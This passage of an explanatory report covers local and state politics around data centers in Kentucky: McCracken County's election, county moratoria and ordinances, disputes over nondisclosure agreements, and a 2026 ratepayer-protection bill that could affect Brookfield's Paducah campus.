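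There is no public record of McCracken County adopting a data center ordinance or moratorium, or voting on the campus. The November election gave voters little chance to decide the question because Clymer and Bray both supported the project. Clymer won a third term as judge-executive by 12,677 votes to 7,558, according to West Kentucky Star's *Clymer re-elected as McCracken Judge-executive over Bray*. Danielle Guminski, a nurse practitioner, also ran as a write-in candidate (Operle, 2026, *2026 McCracken County Judge-Executive general election*).

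### The dispute across Kentucky

Other counties have been less welcoming. At least 30 of Kentucky's 120 counties had adopted data center ordinances or moratoria by August 2026, according to *The data center fight in Kentucky is about democracy* (Bailey, 2026). Not all 30 are trying to keep data centers out, because a moratorium pauses new projects but an ordinance may allow them under certain conditions. Bailey also wrote that some local officials may have lost their seats in the May primaries because they supported data centers.

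Secrecy causes much of the anger. Developers often ask officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, which can keep the officials from seeking outside advice. WEKU (2026) reported that more than 50 people signed up to speak at a meeting in Boyd County, where residents asked about agreements that developers had wanted the judge-executives to sign. *Neighbors to Kentucky hyperscale data centers demand transparency* (Goodman, 2026) reports that residents had to show identification to enter an information meeting in Carroll County, and that organizers kept out journalists who lived elsewhere.

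Wright blamed Democrats for a "fear campaign" about data centers on the morning of the Paducah announcement, but many Republicans also voted for a bill to protect ratepayers, which passed Kentucky's Republican-controlled House by 90 to 8 in the 2026 session. The bill stalled in the Senate. Five other data center bills didn't get hearings, according to Martin. Republican leaders still want the industry to grow. House Speaker David Osborne has said that building enough power for it is a matter of national security, and Senate President Robert Stivers wrote that communities could welcome data centers if developers paid the full cost of their infrastructure.

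State Representative Adam Moore, a Lexington Democrat, organized a public listening session in Frankfort for October 1. West Kentucky Star's *Kentuckians can weigh in on data centers Thursday in Frankfort* quoted him as saying that people felt they had too little voice in these decisions. Republican lawmakers have signaled that they will discuss ratepayer protections again in 2027, according to LINK nky.

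A new version of the 2026 bill could affect Paducah directly. The 2026 bill would have made data centers pay in advance for grid upgrades and sign long contracts, but Brookfield could expect similar terms from the PSC anyway. It would also have required any data center with a peak demand above 250 MW to secure a dedicated energy resource, and made the state's tax breaks conditional on compliance. NextEra's gas plant would presumably qualify once it was running. If lawmakers required the resource to be ready when the data center opened, Brookfield would have to keep the campus small until 2032, find another power source, or risk losing a sales tax exemption worth billions of dollars.
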